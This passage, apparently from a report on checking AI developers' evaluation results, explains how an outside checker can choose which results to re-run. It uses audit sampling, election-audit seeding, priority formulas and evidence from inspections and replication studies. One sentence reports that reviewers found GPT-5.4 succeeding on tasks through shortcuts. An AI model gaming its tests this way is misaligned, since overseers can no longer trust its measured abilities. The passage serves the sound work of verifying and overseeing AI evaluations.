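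A checker who wanted a 95% chance of finding at least one of three wrong results would need far more than six draws. Rivest (2006), in *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit*, gives a simple approximation for the number:

*N* × (1 − e^(−3/*k*))

For three wrong results among 36, this comes to about 23 results, or nearly two-thirds of the list. With that many to re-run, it may make sense for the checker to seek funding for the rest as well.

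These figures assume that a re-run always exposes a wrong result, but a re-run of result A, for instance, is unlikely to catch a 3-point error. If each re-run of a wrong result had only a 50% chance of exposing the error, the checker's chance of finding at least one of three wrong results would fall from 43% to about 23%. Six clean re-runs would then be compatible with as many as 27 wrong results out of 36.

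Six randomly chosen re-runs are useful mainly for deterring misreporting and for exploring parts of the list that nobody had reason to suspect. They provide weak assurance about the results that the checker didn't re-run. A published statement that "a random sample of results held up" would be true, but most readers would probably be far more reassured than six re-runs justify.

### Making the draw

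Election officials have worked out in detail how to draw a sample that people with opposing interests will trust. After an American election, officials in some states compare a random sample of paper ballots with the machines' records. *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection*, by Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, explains that anyone who can still change the results after learning which ballots the auditors will examine can cheat on the rest. Even partial knowledge of the selection, such as a known bias in the method, may be enough to defeat the audit.

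The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2023) sets out a procedure that a checker could adapt with few changes. It uses a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. It also uses a seed, a number from which a program generates the whole sample. The same seed always produces the same sample, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

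| Step | Colorado elections | AI evaluation results |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the results | Counties upload their ballot records and hashes on the tenth day after the election | The developer hands over scores, logs, settings and the model version, with a hash |
| Number the items | Each county keeps a list of its ballots | The checker numbers the 36 results outside the certain group |
| Fix the seed | Members of the public roll a ten-sided die at least 20 times on the thirteenth day | Both sides open numbers that they sealed before the freeze |
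| Draw the sample | A published program turns the seed into a list of ballots | The same kind of program picks six of the 36 |
| Record the draw | The state publishes the seed and the selected ballots that day | The checker keeps the seed, the program, the list and the time of the draw |

Colorado still uses dice to set the random seed for its election audits. People at a public meeting rolled 20 of them, one for each digit, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025). In California, the Orange County Registrar of Voters' *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* gives the seed and the name of the sampling program so observers can reproduce the sample.

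Calandrino and colleagues point out that a skilled cheat can swap or doctor dice even when they are rolled in public. If someone could stop one die from ever landing on a number below five, they could safely falsify the count in any precinct whose number contained only digits below five, such as 4,444. The paper's alternative is for several people to roll dice in private and bring their numbers in sealed envelopes. Officials then open the envelopes in public and combine the numbers into one seed. Nobody can predict the seed as long as at least one participant rolls honestly and keeps the numbers secret.

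This arrangement suits an AI developer and a checker who don't fully trust each other. Each contributes a sealed number, so neither can steer the result alone. They could instead agree in advance to use the numbers from a particular public lottery drawn after the freeze. Either way, the checker should make only one draw and keep the record, because a checker who could quietly draw again after getting six expensive tests would no longer be selecting at random.

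#### Keeping every result in the draw

AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 530 Audit Sampling* (2021), the Australian version of the international standard on sampling, requires auditors to give every item a chance of selection. For a checker, this means that even slow hacking tests and awkward laboratory studies must have a chance of being re-run. The chances need not be equal, so a very expensive test can have a lower one, but if a test has no chance of selection, the re-runs cannot catch an error in it.

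A developer could also weaken the draw by splitting results into smaller ones to lengthen the list. If 36 results became 72, six draws would give each result only an 8% chance of being picked, instead of 17%. The checker should therefore decide what counts as a separate result before the draw.

A developer may claim that it can't share the prompts for one of the drawn results, or that it no longer has the right version of the model. If the checker drew a replacement each time, the developer could veto its weakest results one by one. The AUASB allows a replacement when a test doesn't apply to the selected item, such as a cheque that the company had properly cancelled. If the auditor can't test an item, even by another suitable method, the auditor must treat it as an error. When an AI result can't be re-run, the checker should count it as unconfirmed and not replace it. Publicly calling it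 an error would go too far, since a lost model version doesn't show that the score was wrong.

#### Keeping notice short

The freeze stops a developer from changing a reported score, but a developer with three weeks' notice could still prepare for the re-run. The developer could adjust the harness until it reproduced the published score, or issue a correction and present the matter as settled. The engineers in Gujarat avoided this problem by visiting without warning.

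AI checkers can rarely do quite the same, because they need the developer's prompts, software and computing power. An outside checker who asks for the files behind only six results shows the developer which six will be re-run. It is better to ask for the files behind all 40 at the freeze and make the draw just before the re-runs start. Evaluators who work inside the company, as METR's staff now do at Anthropic, may be able to start some re-runs without asking anyone.

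The checker might also hold back the list of selected results for longer than Colorado does. Colorado can publish its selection at once because the ballots are already in sealed containers. AI evaluations have no real equivalent to those seals, unless the checker holds its own copy of everything it needs. A checker without that copy can publish the hash of the result list and the seed at the end, so that others can confirm the selection.

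### Choices that only feel random

A busy checker might find this procedure excessive for six rows from a list and prefer to pick them by eye. Auditors call choosing by eye haphazard selection. The person choosing tries to avoid any pattern or conscious bias but doesn't use random numbers.

People are bad at picking random samples by hand. For *The effectiveness of increasing sample size*, Hall, Herron and colleagues (2001) asked 142 participants to pick haphazard samples from two sets of items, and some items turned up too often. Experts had suggested making haphazard samples up to twice as large to compensate, but larger samples made no statistically significant difference for one set and only a minor difference for the other. An article in the Journal of Accountancy reports that an item's size and location influenced people's choices, and advises auditors to use random selection for critical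 work.

The same thing happens when auditors pick entries from a written list. *Haphazard Sampling* (2013) summarises three experiments in which haphazard samples differed from random ones in several ways. The researchers had expected this because people try to save effort and get a varied sample, and because some entries catch the eye more than others.

An AI checker would probably have the same habits. To save effort, it would avoid the evaluations that take days to set up, which include many of the most important ones. For variety, it would pick one biology test, one hacking test and so on, so a fault that had spoiled several biology tests would be less likely to show up twice. A developer that had worked with the same checker for a few years might notice these habits, even if the checker didn't.

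Taking every sixth result is better than choosing haphazardly but still has drawbacks. The AUASB accepts this method, called systematic selection, but warns auditors to check that the interval doesn't match a pattern in the list. If a developer reported six tests for each model version in the same order, every sixth result would come from the same test. The method also allows only six possible samples from 36 results, compared with about 1.9 million when a program draws six at random.

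### Drawing tasks within one evaluation

A checker can also draw individual tasks at random from a large evaluation. In Colorado, the Secretary of State chooses which election contests to audit partly by how close they were, and a program then randomly draws the ballots. An AI checker could likewise choose an evaluation because its result determines a safeguard level, then draw the tasks at random.

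Sampling is much more efficient here because the population is larger. Suppose a hacking evaluation has 500 tasks and the developer marked 42 wrongly, about the same proportion as three results in 36. By Rivest's formula, the checker needs to examine about 35 tasks, or 7%, for a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong mark. The same chance required re-running 64% of the list of 36 results. The AUASB notes that sampling is often less efficient than other methods for small populations, and a list of 40 results is small.

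The checker can either run the drawn tasks again or read the transcripts of the original attempts. The checker learns very little from re-running a single task, because if a model solves a task 60% of the time, two honest attempts will have different outcomes 48% of the time. The checker therefore has to compare the totals for all the drawn tasks, and with 100 tasks that comparison can be as imprecise as a re-run of result A.

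Reading transcripts avoids that noise, because the checker examines what the model did and whether it was marked correctly. It also needs hardly any computing power. METR's reviewers found GPT-5.4's shortcuts by looking at individual successes. If one success in ten depended on a shortcut, a random sample of 30 transcripts of successes would include at least one such case about 96% of the time, though the checker would still have to recognise it.

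In tests of dangerous abilities, it makes sense for the checker to sample successful and failed attempts separately and read more of the failures, since a broken tool or a refusal can make a model look safer than it is. The checker needs the full log and should draw the transcripts itself rather than accept "typical" cases selected by the developer.

Reading transcripts can't replace re-running evaluations. If the developer tested the wrong version of the model, every transcript may look normal. Transcripts are also evidence only about the evaluation they came from. 35 good transcripts from one hacking test provide no evidence about a biology test that another team ran with different software.

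### What the random re-runs displace

One objection is that a checker with only ten re-runs has too few to choose six at random. Each random re-run takes the place of a result the checker could have chosen for a reason, and six random re-runs provide little assurance about the rest of the list.

How much this matters depends on which results the fifth to tenth targeted re-runs would have covered. In the invented case, the next candidate might be result B, whose true score has only about a 1% chance of reaching the threshold even if weak elicitation hid 5 points of ability. B could be wrong for some other reason, but so could any of the 36 results in the draw, and each has a one-in-six chance of being re-run. The checker therefore loses little by not guaranteeing B a re-run. An error in a randomly drawn result would often matter less than one in B, but the checker would have no chance of finding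 it without the draw.

The objection also assumes that the checker knows which results matter. The checker judges materiality by guessing which errors are plausible, and it identifies anomalies using predictions that can easily be off by several points. If random re-runs keep turning up serious errors, the checker learns that its targeting rules are poor. It could not learn this by re-running only the results that those rules select.

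In other cases the objection is right. If ten results could each reverse a release decision, as result E could, and each had a realistic chance of being wrong, the checker should re-run those ten. Reserving one re-run for a randomly chosen result would accomplish very little, because each of the 31 results outside the certain group would have only about a 3% chance of selection. The checker would do better to read a few randomly chosen transcripts from each result it couldn't re-run. Ten from each of the other 30 results would mean reading 300 transcripts, which takes staff time but leaves all ten re-runs for the results that could reverse the decision.

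## Combining the criteria under a fixed budget

Materiality, closeness to a threshold and odd scores each select different results, and the random share also uses part of the budget. With ten re-runs for 40 results, the checker needs a rule for how many re-runs go to each criterion and how many to the random share.

The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence, lets auditors test every item, pick specific items or draw a sample. Testing every item makes sense when an account consists of a few large items, when no other method gives enough evidence about a serious risk, or when software can do the testing. An auditor may pick specific items because they are large, suspicious, unusual, especially prone to risk or have a history of error. But the auditor can project findings to the rest of the account only from a sample, not from items picked this way.

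The PCAOB's sampling standard combines two of these methods. Auditors examine every item that is too important to leave to chance and sample the rest, just as the checker re-runs four results with certainty and draws six more at random. The checker can still check the arithmetic and expected scores for every result, since this needs no re-runs.

The checker still has to decide how many draws are needed, which results belong in the certain group, and whether the others should have equal chances of being drawn.

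### How the developer's own controls change the number of re-runs

Auditors do less testing of their own when a company's internal checks work well. They reason about this with the audit risk model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance of a serious error before anyone checks for it. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to prevent or catch the error. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. Audit risk is the chance that a serious error occurs and neither the company's checks nor the auditor catches it.

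The PCAOB splits detection risk into the chance that analytical procedures miss an error and the chance that tests of individual items miss it. In one of its examples, the auditor accepts an audit risk of 5% and sets inherent risk at 100%. If the company's controls would catch half of the errors and analytical procedures would catch half of the remainder, the tests of individual items can have at most a 20% chance of missing an error (0.05 ÷ (1 × 0.5 × 0.5)). With no useful controls, the limit falls to 10%.

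To apply this to AI results, suppose that re-running a wrong result always exposes the error, and that the checker considers five wrong results out of the 36 too many. The table uses the same 5% audit risk and 100% inherent risk.

| Chance that controls miss the errors | Chance that comparisons with expected scores miss them | Acceptable chance that the draws miss them | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|
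| 100% | 100% | 5% | 16 |
| 50% | 100% | 10% | 13 |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 10 |
| 50% | 30% | 33% | 7 |
| 10% | 100% | 50% | 5 |

Six draws would be enough only for a developer with good controls.

Real auditing rules vary about as much. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023), which covers audits of EU funding programmes, the confidence level should be at least 60% where control systems are reliable and at least 90% where they aren't. On this list, that would mean about six and 13 draws. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed six large accounting firms. One requires 30% confidence when risks are low and other checks are effective, and 95% when the opposite is true, which would mean three and 16 draws.

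An AI developer's controls might include a second person who approves the settings before each run, software that records the exact model version, and a reviewer who compares the system card with the run log. The checker has to test these controls before relying on them. Under GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026), auditors of US federal agencies may reduce their other testing only after finding the controls effective. In an example from the PCAOB, an auditor who finds no failures in a sample of 60 items can be reasonably confident that the control fails less than 5% of the time. Two or more failures would undermine that conclusion.

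A list of 40 results is too short for such a test, but a run log may contain hundreds of runs. The checker could draw 60 runs and check each for the second person's approval. If an approval is missing, the checker should rely less on that control, although the score may still be correct.

The model is more reliable for deciding whether to do more or less checking than for calculating exact amounts. The PCAOB warns that the model leaves out some relevant factors. Multiplying the risks also assumes they are independent, which they aren't if the developer and the checker share a faulty harness. Controls work better against accidents than against a shared wish for a low score. For example, when New York teachers marked near-miss exam papers a second time as a control, they seem to have inflated the scores.

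A checker who needs 13 draws but has the budget for only six can't make up the difference by assuming the controls work. The European Court of Auditors' *Assurance model* tells auditors who can't reach the required confidence to get evidence in other ways or limit their conclusion.

### The priority of a result

The certain group should contain the results for which a re-run would do the most good. A checker can estimate this as

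priority = chance of a decision-changing error × harm of the wrong decision × chance that a re-run would reveal the error ÷ cost

The table applies the formula to four of the invented results. Harm is relative, and a wrong release counts as twice as harmful as a wrong safeguard level. Cost is in staff-days, and the priorities are multiplied by 1,000 for readability.

| Result | Chance of a decision-changing error | Harm | Chance of revealing it | Cost | Priority |
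|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 5% | 2 | 90% | 1 day | 90 |
| A | 32% | 1 | 20% | 1 day | 64 |
| C | 18% | 1 | 30% | 3 days | 18 |
| B | 1% | 1 | 90% | 5 days | 2 |

For A, the chance of error is the 27% chance that the true score reaches the threshold, plus an assumed 5% for a fault in the run, such as a wrong setting. For C, it is 13% plus the same 5%. E's pass is unlikely to be due to luck, so only the 5% applies. B gets 1% because a fault would have to have lowered its score by about 20 points for the result to be wrong.

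E comes first even though A is about six times as likely to be wrong. A serious fault in E's filter test would usually be obvious in a re-run. If A's true score is above 60% and the reported score was low by chance, a re-run on 100 new questions has only about an 8% chance of scoring two standard errors higher than the reported score, compared with about 13% for C. Faults are easier to see than unlucky scores, so the overall chance that a re-run reveals an error is higher, at about 20% for A and 30% for C.

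All these inputs are rough, especially harm, which has no natural unit. The checker should change them and see whether the plan changes.

| Changed assumption | E | A | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 64 | 18 | 2 |
| All four wrong decisions are equally harmful | 45 | 64 | 18 | 2 |
| The chance of a fault in E is 2% | 36 | 64 | 18 | 2 |
| Every re-run takes one day | 90 | 64 | 54 | 9 |
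| A wrong decision based on C is six times as harmful | 90 | 64 | 108 | 2 |
| A's re-run uses 740 new questions, takes seven days and has an 80% chance of revealing the error | 90 | 37 | 18 | 2 |

A and E swap places easily, but this hardly matters because the budget covers both. B ranks last every time, and would have to be ten times as likely to be wrong to tie with C. The order matters most at the edge of the certain group, so the checker should spend any remaining time improving the estimates for results near that edge.

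Result D, the oddly low score, belongs in the certain group if the developer can't explain it. A re-run of D takes about a day and would reveal a 15-point error about nine times in ten. Even a 10% chance that such an error would change a decision gives D a priority of 90, the same as E's. The certain group is therefore A, C, D and E, which together take about six days, compared with five for B alone.

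The possibility of weak elicitation hardly changes A's priority, because an exact re-run would repeat the weakness. A run with better prompts should go on the list as a separate candidate with its own cost.

### How scientists choose studies to replicate

Scientists also have far more results to check than they can afford to repeat. Isager, van Aert and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding what to replicate*, propose choosing studies by their *replication value*:

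replication value = value of knowing whether a claim is true × uncertainty about the claim

In this model, uncertainty runs from 0 to 1, and a claim's usefulness is its value times (1 − uncertainty). A perfect replication would remove all the uncertainty, so usefulness would rise by value × uncertainty. A real replication leaves some doubt, so this is an upper limit. Replication value can rank studies but can't show that one is twice as important to replicate as another.

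This is close to the priority formula, which uses harm instead of value and the chance of a decision-changing error instead of uncertainty. Isager and colleagues also discuss cost and how much a replication would reduce uncertainty, but they leave both out of the basic definition. They argue that the order will still be right on average if how much uncertainty a replication removes is unrelated to replication value.

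That condition fails for results near a threshold. A is so close to the threshold that it is likely to be on the wrong side, but that closeness also makes the error hard to reveal. If the checker left out the chance of revealing the error, A would rank well ahead of E, with a priority of 320 to E's 100.

Estimating value and uncertainty for every study takes a lot of work, so Isager, van ’t Veer and Lakens (2025), in *Replication value as a function of citation impact and sample size*, suggest a shortcut:

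replication value ≈ citations ÷ (years since publication + 1) × 1 ÷ √(number of participants)

The formula uses citations as a proxy for value and a small sample as a proxy for uncertainty. AI results have no useful equivalent of citations, but a checker could still use the number of test items to estimate uncertainty. With equal harm, the order would be C, B, A, E. B would come second because it has only 50 tasks, even though its score is 20 points below the threshold. The formula accounts for how imprecise a score is but not for whether that imprecision could change a decision.

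The evidence for the shortcut is also thin. Isager and colleagues compared 167 replicated psychology studies with 4,071 others, most of which had not been replicated as far as they could tell. The median replication value was 1.01 for the replicated studies and 0.22 for the others. This suggests that the formula roughly matches researchers' choices of what to replicate, but it doesn't show whether those choices were good. Isager and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and don't recommend using the formula without further validation.

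Critics object to the formula's inputs. In *Thinking beyond RVCN*, Pittelkow, Field and van Ravenzwaaij call the formula a good starting point but too simple for the choice it is meant to guide. In *Replication Value Increases With Transparency, Test Severity, and Societal Impact*, Bekkers proposes replacing citations and sample size with a claim's impact on society, how severely the study tested it, and how much a replication would reveal. Impact and how much a replication would reveal seem much closer to what an AI checker needs.

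The shortcut does at least work on a large scale. Isager, Lakens and colleagues (2023) used it to rank 1,358 brain-imaging studies in *Exploring a formal approach to selecting studies for replication*. They also tried to collect statistics on each study's main finding, but gave up because they often couldn't tell which statistical test supported it. An AI checker could easily have the same trouble matching scores to the decisions they support, which is a good reason to fill in that column of the result list before calculating any priorities.

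### Giving riskier results a higher chance

The 36 results outside the certain group don't need equal chances of selection. Financial auditors often give larger items a higher chance through monetary unit sampling, which Christensen and colleagues found was the dominant method for testing individual items among the firms they surveyed. This method gives every dollar in an account the same chance of selection, so a $10,000 invoice is ten times as likely to be selected as a $1,000 invoice.

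Suppose an auditor wants 50 selections from an account of $1 million. The auditor starts at a random dollar and then selects every 20,000th dollar, along with the invoice that contains it. Any invoice of $20,000 or more is certain to be selected. In the European Commission's version, auditors examine all items above this interval separately and calculate a new interval for the rest. The result is much like having one group that is always checked and a random share of the rest.

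An AI checker can weight each result by risk instead of dollars. The priorities themselves are too rough and too far apart to use as weights. If a result with a 2% chance of selection were drawn and found to be wrong, it would count as 50 wrong results on a list of 36. Weighting by two or three broad groups is safer.

In the invented case, the checker gives double weight to 12 of the 36 results. These might include B, other material results that narrowly missed the certain group, and tests that the developer has had to correct before. The other 24 have a weight of one, so the total is 12 × 2 + 24 × 1 = 48. With six draws, the selection probabilities are

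6 × 2 ÷ 48 = 25% for each of the 12

6 × 1 ÷ 48 = 12.5% for each of the 24

The easiest way to get these chances is to draw three results at random from each group.

Weighting helps if the checker has judged the risks well. If three results are wrong and all three are among the 12 with more weight, the chance of finding at least one rises from 43% with equal weights to 62%. If all three are among the other 24, it falls to 34%. That loss is tolerable because every result still has a reasonable chance of being selected, but it would be much larger if the checker gave the 12 five or ten times the weight of the others.

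#### Estimating how many results are wrong

Unequal chances affect what a finding means. If one of the six drawn results is wrong, the checker can't simply conclude that about one in six of the whole list is wrong, because riskier results were more likely to be drawn. Each wrong result has to count as one divided by its selection probability:

estimated number of wrong results = sum of 1 ÷ selection probability, over the wrong results found

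Each wrong result among the 12 counts as 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 wrong results, and each one among the 24 counts as 8. Weighting results this way gives the Horvitz–Thompson estimate, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson introduced in 1952.

The estimate is right on average, but a single estimate from such a small sample can be far off. Suppose exactly one of the 36 results is wrong and it is among the 12. The checker has a 25% chance of drawing it and estimating four wrong results, and a 75% chance of missing it and estimating none, which averages to the correct count of one.

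Suppose the checker finds one wrong result among the three drawn from the 12 and none among the three drawn from the 24. If that were the only wrong result on the list, the chance of this outcome would be 25%. If ten results were wrong, five in each group, it would be 23%. The draw therefore provides almost no evidence about whether one result is wrong or ten. A checker who reports the estimate of four should report this uncertainty too.

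Wrong results in the certain group count once each, because the checker was sure to re-run them. If A is wrong and so is one of the three results drawn from the 12, the estimate for the whole list is 1 + 4 = 5 wrong results, since each of the three represents four of the 12. The PCAOB uses the same approach for monetary errors. Auditors project the errors in each sampled group separately, then add them to the errors in the items they examined in full.

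A wrong result should be included in the projection even when it has a good explanation. An AI developer will often be able to explain a single wrong result as a one-off typing mistake, but the same kind of mistake may have affected results outside the sample. Accounting firms generally require their auditors to project errors, though Christensen and colleagues report that some teams don't, sometimes because the error in the sample looks small. Firms also differ on whether a team may treat an error as a one-off.

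### Points, ranked lists and expert judgment

Using the priority formula requires estimating probabilities, which many people dislike. A checker could instead award points, say three for closeness to a threshold, three for materiality and two for an odd score, and re-run the results with the highest totals. This method is quick and easy to explain, but a result that affects no decision can still rank high because it is close to a threshold and has an odd score. The priority formula would give that result a priority of zero, because an error in it has no chance of changing a decision.

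Adding up points can also count the same fault twice. If a broken tool lowers a score, the result may fall just below its threshold and look odd compared with the model's other scores, and it would get points for both. The problem is worse if the tool affected three tests, because all three could reach the top of the list when one re-run might have been enough to find the fault. A result with 7.3 points also ranks above one with 7.1, although nobody can estimate the criteria to a tenth of a point.

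A ranked list avoids false precision, but it hides how far apart the results are. In the first priority table, E and A are fairly close, while B is far behind C, but a ranking makes these gaps look equal. The list can also fill up with results that share one cause, unless the checker groups those results first and re-ranks the others after choosing one from each group.

Experts are better than formulas at spotting shared causes. Someone who has built test harnesses may see at once that three odd biology scores come from the same grader. A formula can detect this only if the list records the grader for each score. But an expert's choice is hard for others to reproduce, and the expert may have habits or sympathies that affect it. Isager and colleagues similarly note that detailed reviews of studies add nuance but take time and are hard to do systematically and without bias. They therefore suggest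 using a formula to produce a shortlist and having people examine only the studies on it.

This division of labour seems right for AI results too, but a formula can miss an important result, so an expert should also be able to add results to the shortlist or remove them, giving a written reason each time. The checker can keep these reasons and later see whether the expert's changes led to more errors being found than the formula alone would have.

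Under all three methods, a developer who learns a fixed rule can adjust its results to suit. But if the rule is secret, the checker can change it after seeing the results. Isager and colleagues recommend registering the formula and selection criteria in advance to prevent opportunistic choices. A checker can do this without revealing the rule to the developer beforehand by publishing a hash of the rule before the freeze and the rule itself after the re-runs. The developer will then know the rule next time, so the random share is still needed.

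### The whole procedure

The steps below use the numbers from the invented case. A checker with a different budget can keep the order and change the numbers.

1. Write down the plausible error sizes, the method for predicting scores, the tolerances, the priority formula and the rule for weights. Publish a hash of the document.
2. Have the developer freeze all 40 results and hand over the scores, logs, settings and model version. Fill in the result list, and look in the run log for results that the developer left out.
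3. Recalculate every score from the raw counts. Ask about any that don't match.
4. Change each result by its plausible error and apply the developer's decision rule again. Mark the result as material if the decision changes.
5. Measure each result's distance from its threshold in standard errors.
6. Compare each score with its expected value. Ask the developer to explain any anomalous scores, and check the explanations against the logs.
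7. Test the developer's controls on about 60 runs from the log. If they fail, seek a budget for more draws or plan a narrower conclusion.
8. Group results that share a harness, grader or model copy, and choose one from each group to re-run first. Estimate priorities, vary the assumptions, and let an expert review the shortlist. Put A, C, D and E in the certain group.
9. Give double weight to 12 of the other 36 results. Record the selection probabilities, 25% for each of the 12 and 12.5% for each of the 24.
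10. Just before the re-runs start, make one random draw of three results from each group. If the developer can't provide what a re-run needs, record the result as unconfirmed and don't replace it.
11. Re-run all ten results using the developer's final set-up, and compare each new score with the reported one.
12. Count each wrong result in the certain group once, each one drawn from the 12 as four, and each one drawn from the 24 as eight. Report the total with its uncertainty, and list the unconfirmed results separately.

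## Whether targeted selection finds more errors than random selection

The procedure gives four of the ten re-runs to results that the checker has some reason to doubt. This helps only if doubtful results are wrong more often than others, or wrong in ways that matter more. The Frontier Model Forum recommends targeting but doesn't compare it with random choice. The *DualEval* experiment offers a little support for targeting. Researchers planted errors in the marks for single questions, and a search for surprising successes found them more often than guessing would have. But a checker has to find real mistakes in whole results. The evidence about real mistakes comes from fields with more experience of inspection, and it is mixed.

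### Going where the damage is worst

Some of the strongest support for targeted selection comes from pollution inspections in Gujarat, India, where the regulator's inspectors normally decide which plants to visit. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to double the inspection rate at some plants, and assigned the extra visits at random. Those plants complied only slightly better afterwards, and the random visits found fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose.

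The researchers also modeled how the regulator picks its targets. In the model, inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Nobody observed this difference directly, and it depends on the assumption that the regulator chooses its visits to cut pollution as much as possible.

The regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted, but it relied heavily on that information when deciding where to inspect. Half the plants got less than one inspection a year, while the ones it expected to pollute most could get ten. Targeting may therefore be worthwhile even when it is based on poor information, at least where a few offenders cause much of the damage.

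Workplace inspections in the United States provide similar evidence. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) randomly assigned some inspections in a programme for dangerous workplaces. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% drop. Using machine learning, they estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most. Inspecting the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have been nearly as effective.

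Johnson and colleagues estimated what these other rules would have achieved but didn't test them in practice. They could make the estimate because OSHA had selected some workplaces for inspection at random. Without random selection, it would have been much harder to separate the effect of an inspection from the differences between workplaces.

Tax audits are a closer match to re-runs than the pollution and injury examples, because audits look for errors rather than consequences. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, audits some returns because they look suspicious and others at random to estimate total unpaid tax. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) used past random audits in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* to compare ways of choosing which returns to audit. The IRS had already audited every return in the data, so the researchers knew what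 each choice would have found.

In a simulation, a program picked 600 tax returns a year from more than 10,000, for the years 2006 to 2014. Picking at random recovered $12.7 million in total. Always picking the returns with the highest predicted unpaid tax recovered $43.6 million, 3.4 times as much.

The difference in the number of errors was much smaller. About 47% of the random audits and 63% of the targeted ones found at least $200 of unpaid tax, so targeted audits found errors only about 1.35 times as often. Most of the advantage of targeting came from finding bigger errors. This supports using materiality as a criterion, since a checker cares more about one error that would reverse a release decision than about several that would change nothing.

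### When almost every site has a problem

Evidence from clinical trials is less favourable to targeted selection. A large trial may run at more than a hundred hospitals, and the organisers can't visit them all often. Many therefore watch for warning signs, such as late paperwork or departures from the treatment plan, and visit the hospitals that show the most. Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018), in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, tested this practice in three cancer trials. They matched 42 flagged hospitals with 42 unflagged ones that had similar numbers of patients and had been in the trial for about as long. Monitors made the same planned checks at both hospitals in each pair, usually within four weeks of each other.

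The table shows how many sites had at least one new serious problem, meaning one that the organisers graded as major or critical and didn't already know about.

| Problems counted | Flagged sites | Unflagged sites |
|---|---|---|
| All serious problems | 88% | 81% |
| All except those about renewed consent | 86% | 60% |
| All except those about any consent | 69% | 45% |
| Critical problems only | 36% | 19% |

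The first row shows the study's main test, and chance could easily explain the difference. About half of the serious problems concerned renewed consent, where a hospital must ask patients to sign again after an update, typically a minor change to the list of side effects. Before the first analysis, a review committee that didn't know which sites were flagged recommended a second comparison that left out the renewed-consent problems. That comparison showed a clear gap of 26 percentage points. Flagged sites also had critical problems about twice as often, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

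Someone checking AI evaluations could get the same disappointing result by counting every mismatch as an error. If most system cards leave out a setting or give a wrong date somewhere, suspicious and unsuspicious results will look equally bad. Targeting can show an advantage only if the checker counts only errors serious enough to be uncommon.

Stenning and colleagues acknowledge that the study was small and that the staff knew which sites were flagged. Their comparison may also slightly overstate the benefit of targeting, because they chose the unflagged sites partly for having few warning signs. A random sample would have included some flagged sites and probably revealed more problems.

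The individual warning signs were also poor predictors. Only three had even a modest link with serious problems: slow answers to queries about data, departures from the treatment plan, and "general concern", which was mostly the staff's own judgment. Combining several signs worked no better than using the best one alone. Recruiting many patients, a common reason for a visit, didn't predict problems at all. A checker therefore has little reason to expect a complex score based on plausible warning signs to do better, but should probably note which developers are slow to answer questions.

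### Predicting which results will fail

People may be better than checklists at spotting doubtful results. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues let 162 researchers bet on whether 41 published social science experiments would replicate. They used the price of a bet on each study, between 0 and 1, as the group's estimate of the chance that the study would replicate. They then repeated the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two drawn at random from the remaining 17. A study counted as replicated if the repeat found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

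Ten of the 12 highest-priced studies replicated, compared with four of the 12 lowest-priced. This suggests the traders had some ability to tell strong studies from weak ones, but Holzmeister and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive because the numbers are small.

It is harder to say how much better the traders did than chance. The 12 lowest-priced studies produced eight failures. Both of the studies drawn at random from the 17 in the middle also failed. By the usual 95% standard, this means at least five of those 17 would have failed. Adding the failures among the lowest- and highest-priced studies gives between 15 and 27 failures among all 41. Twelve randomly chosen studies would then have included between about four and eight failures, so targeting may have nearly doubled the number found or added almost nothing.

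The answer also depends on what counts as a failure. A checker of AI results wants to know whether the new score differs from the reported one by more than chance, but the traders were betting on a slightly different question. At a reviewer's suggestion, Holzmeister and colleagues later applied a criterion like the checker's. Six of the 12 highest-priced studies failed it, compared with only three of the 12 lowest-priced. This reversed the traders' ranking, although with so few studies that could be luck.

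Sample size partly explains the reversal. A small study's estimate is so imprecise that a new result rarely contradicts it, even if the new result shows no effect. Result A has the same problem because it is based on only 100 questions.

#### Cheaper ways to predict

A simple poll predicted the outcomes nearly as well as the market and was easier to organise. Before trading began, the same researchers estimated each study's chance of replicating. Their average estimates had a correlation of 0.48 with the outcomes, compared with 0.51 for the market prices. They generally rated their own expertise on the topics as low, and there was no sign that they predicted better as a group on studies they felt they knew more about. A checker could spend an afternoon asking a dozen evaluators for a probability on each of the 40 results, and record the answers to compare with the re-runs.

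Even the published p-values helped predict which studies would replicate. A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect, and researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as a finding. Studies with higher p-values, closer to that cut-off, replicated less often. The correlation was −0.40, compared with −0.33 to −0.57 in three earlier projects. This is fairly good evidence for closely checking results that narrowly pass. But it only shows that narrow passes are more likely to miss the cut-off when repeated, which can happen without any mistake.

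Published numbers are less useful if the inspected party can distort them. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* reports that when OSHA targeted firms by injury rate alone, inspectors visited many fully compliant firms and missed others whose rates were low because they reported inaccurately. An AI developer likewise supplies the scores that the checker uses to pick targets.

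### Why the betting needed random draws

Holzmeister and colleagues included the two random draws to give traders a reason to bet honestly on every study, not to estimate the failure rate. The team could pay out only on studies that it repeated, and everyone knew the selection rule. If the team had repeated only the studies at the two ends, a bet on a study in the middle would never have paid anything.

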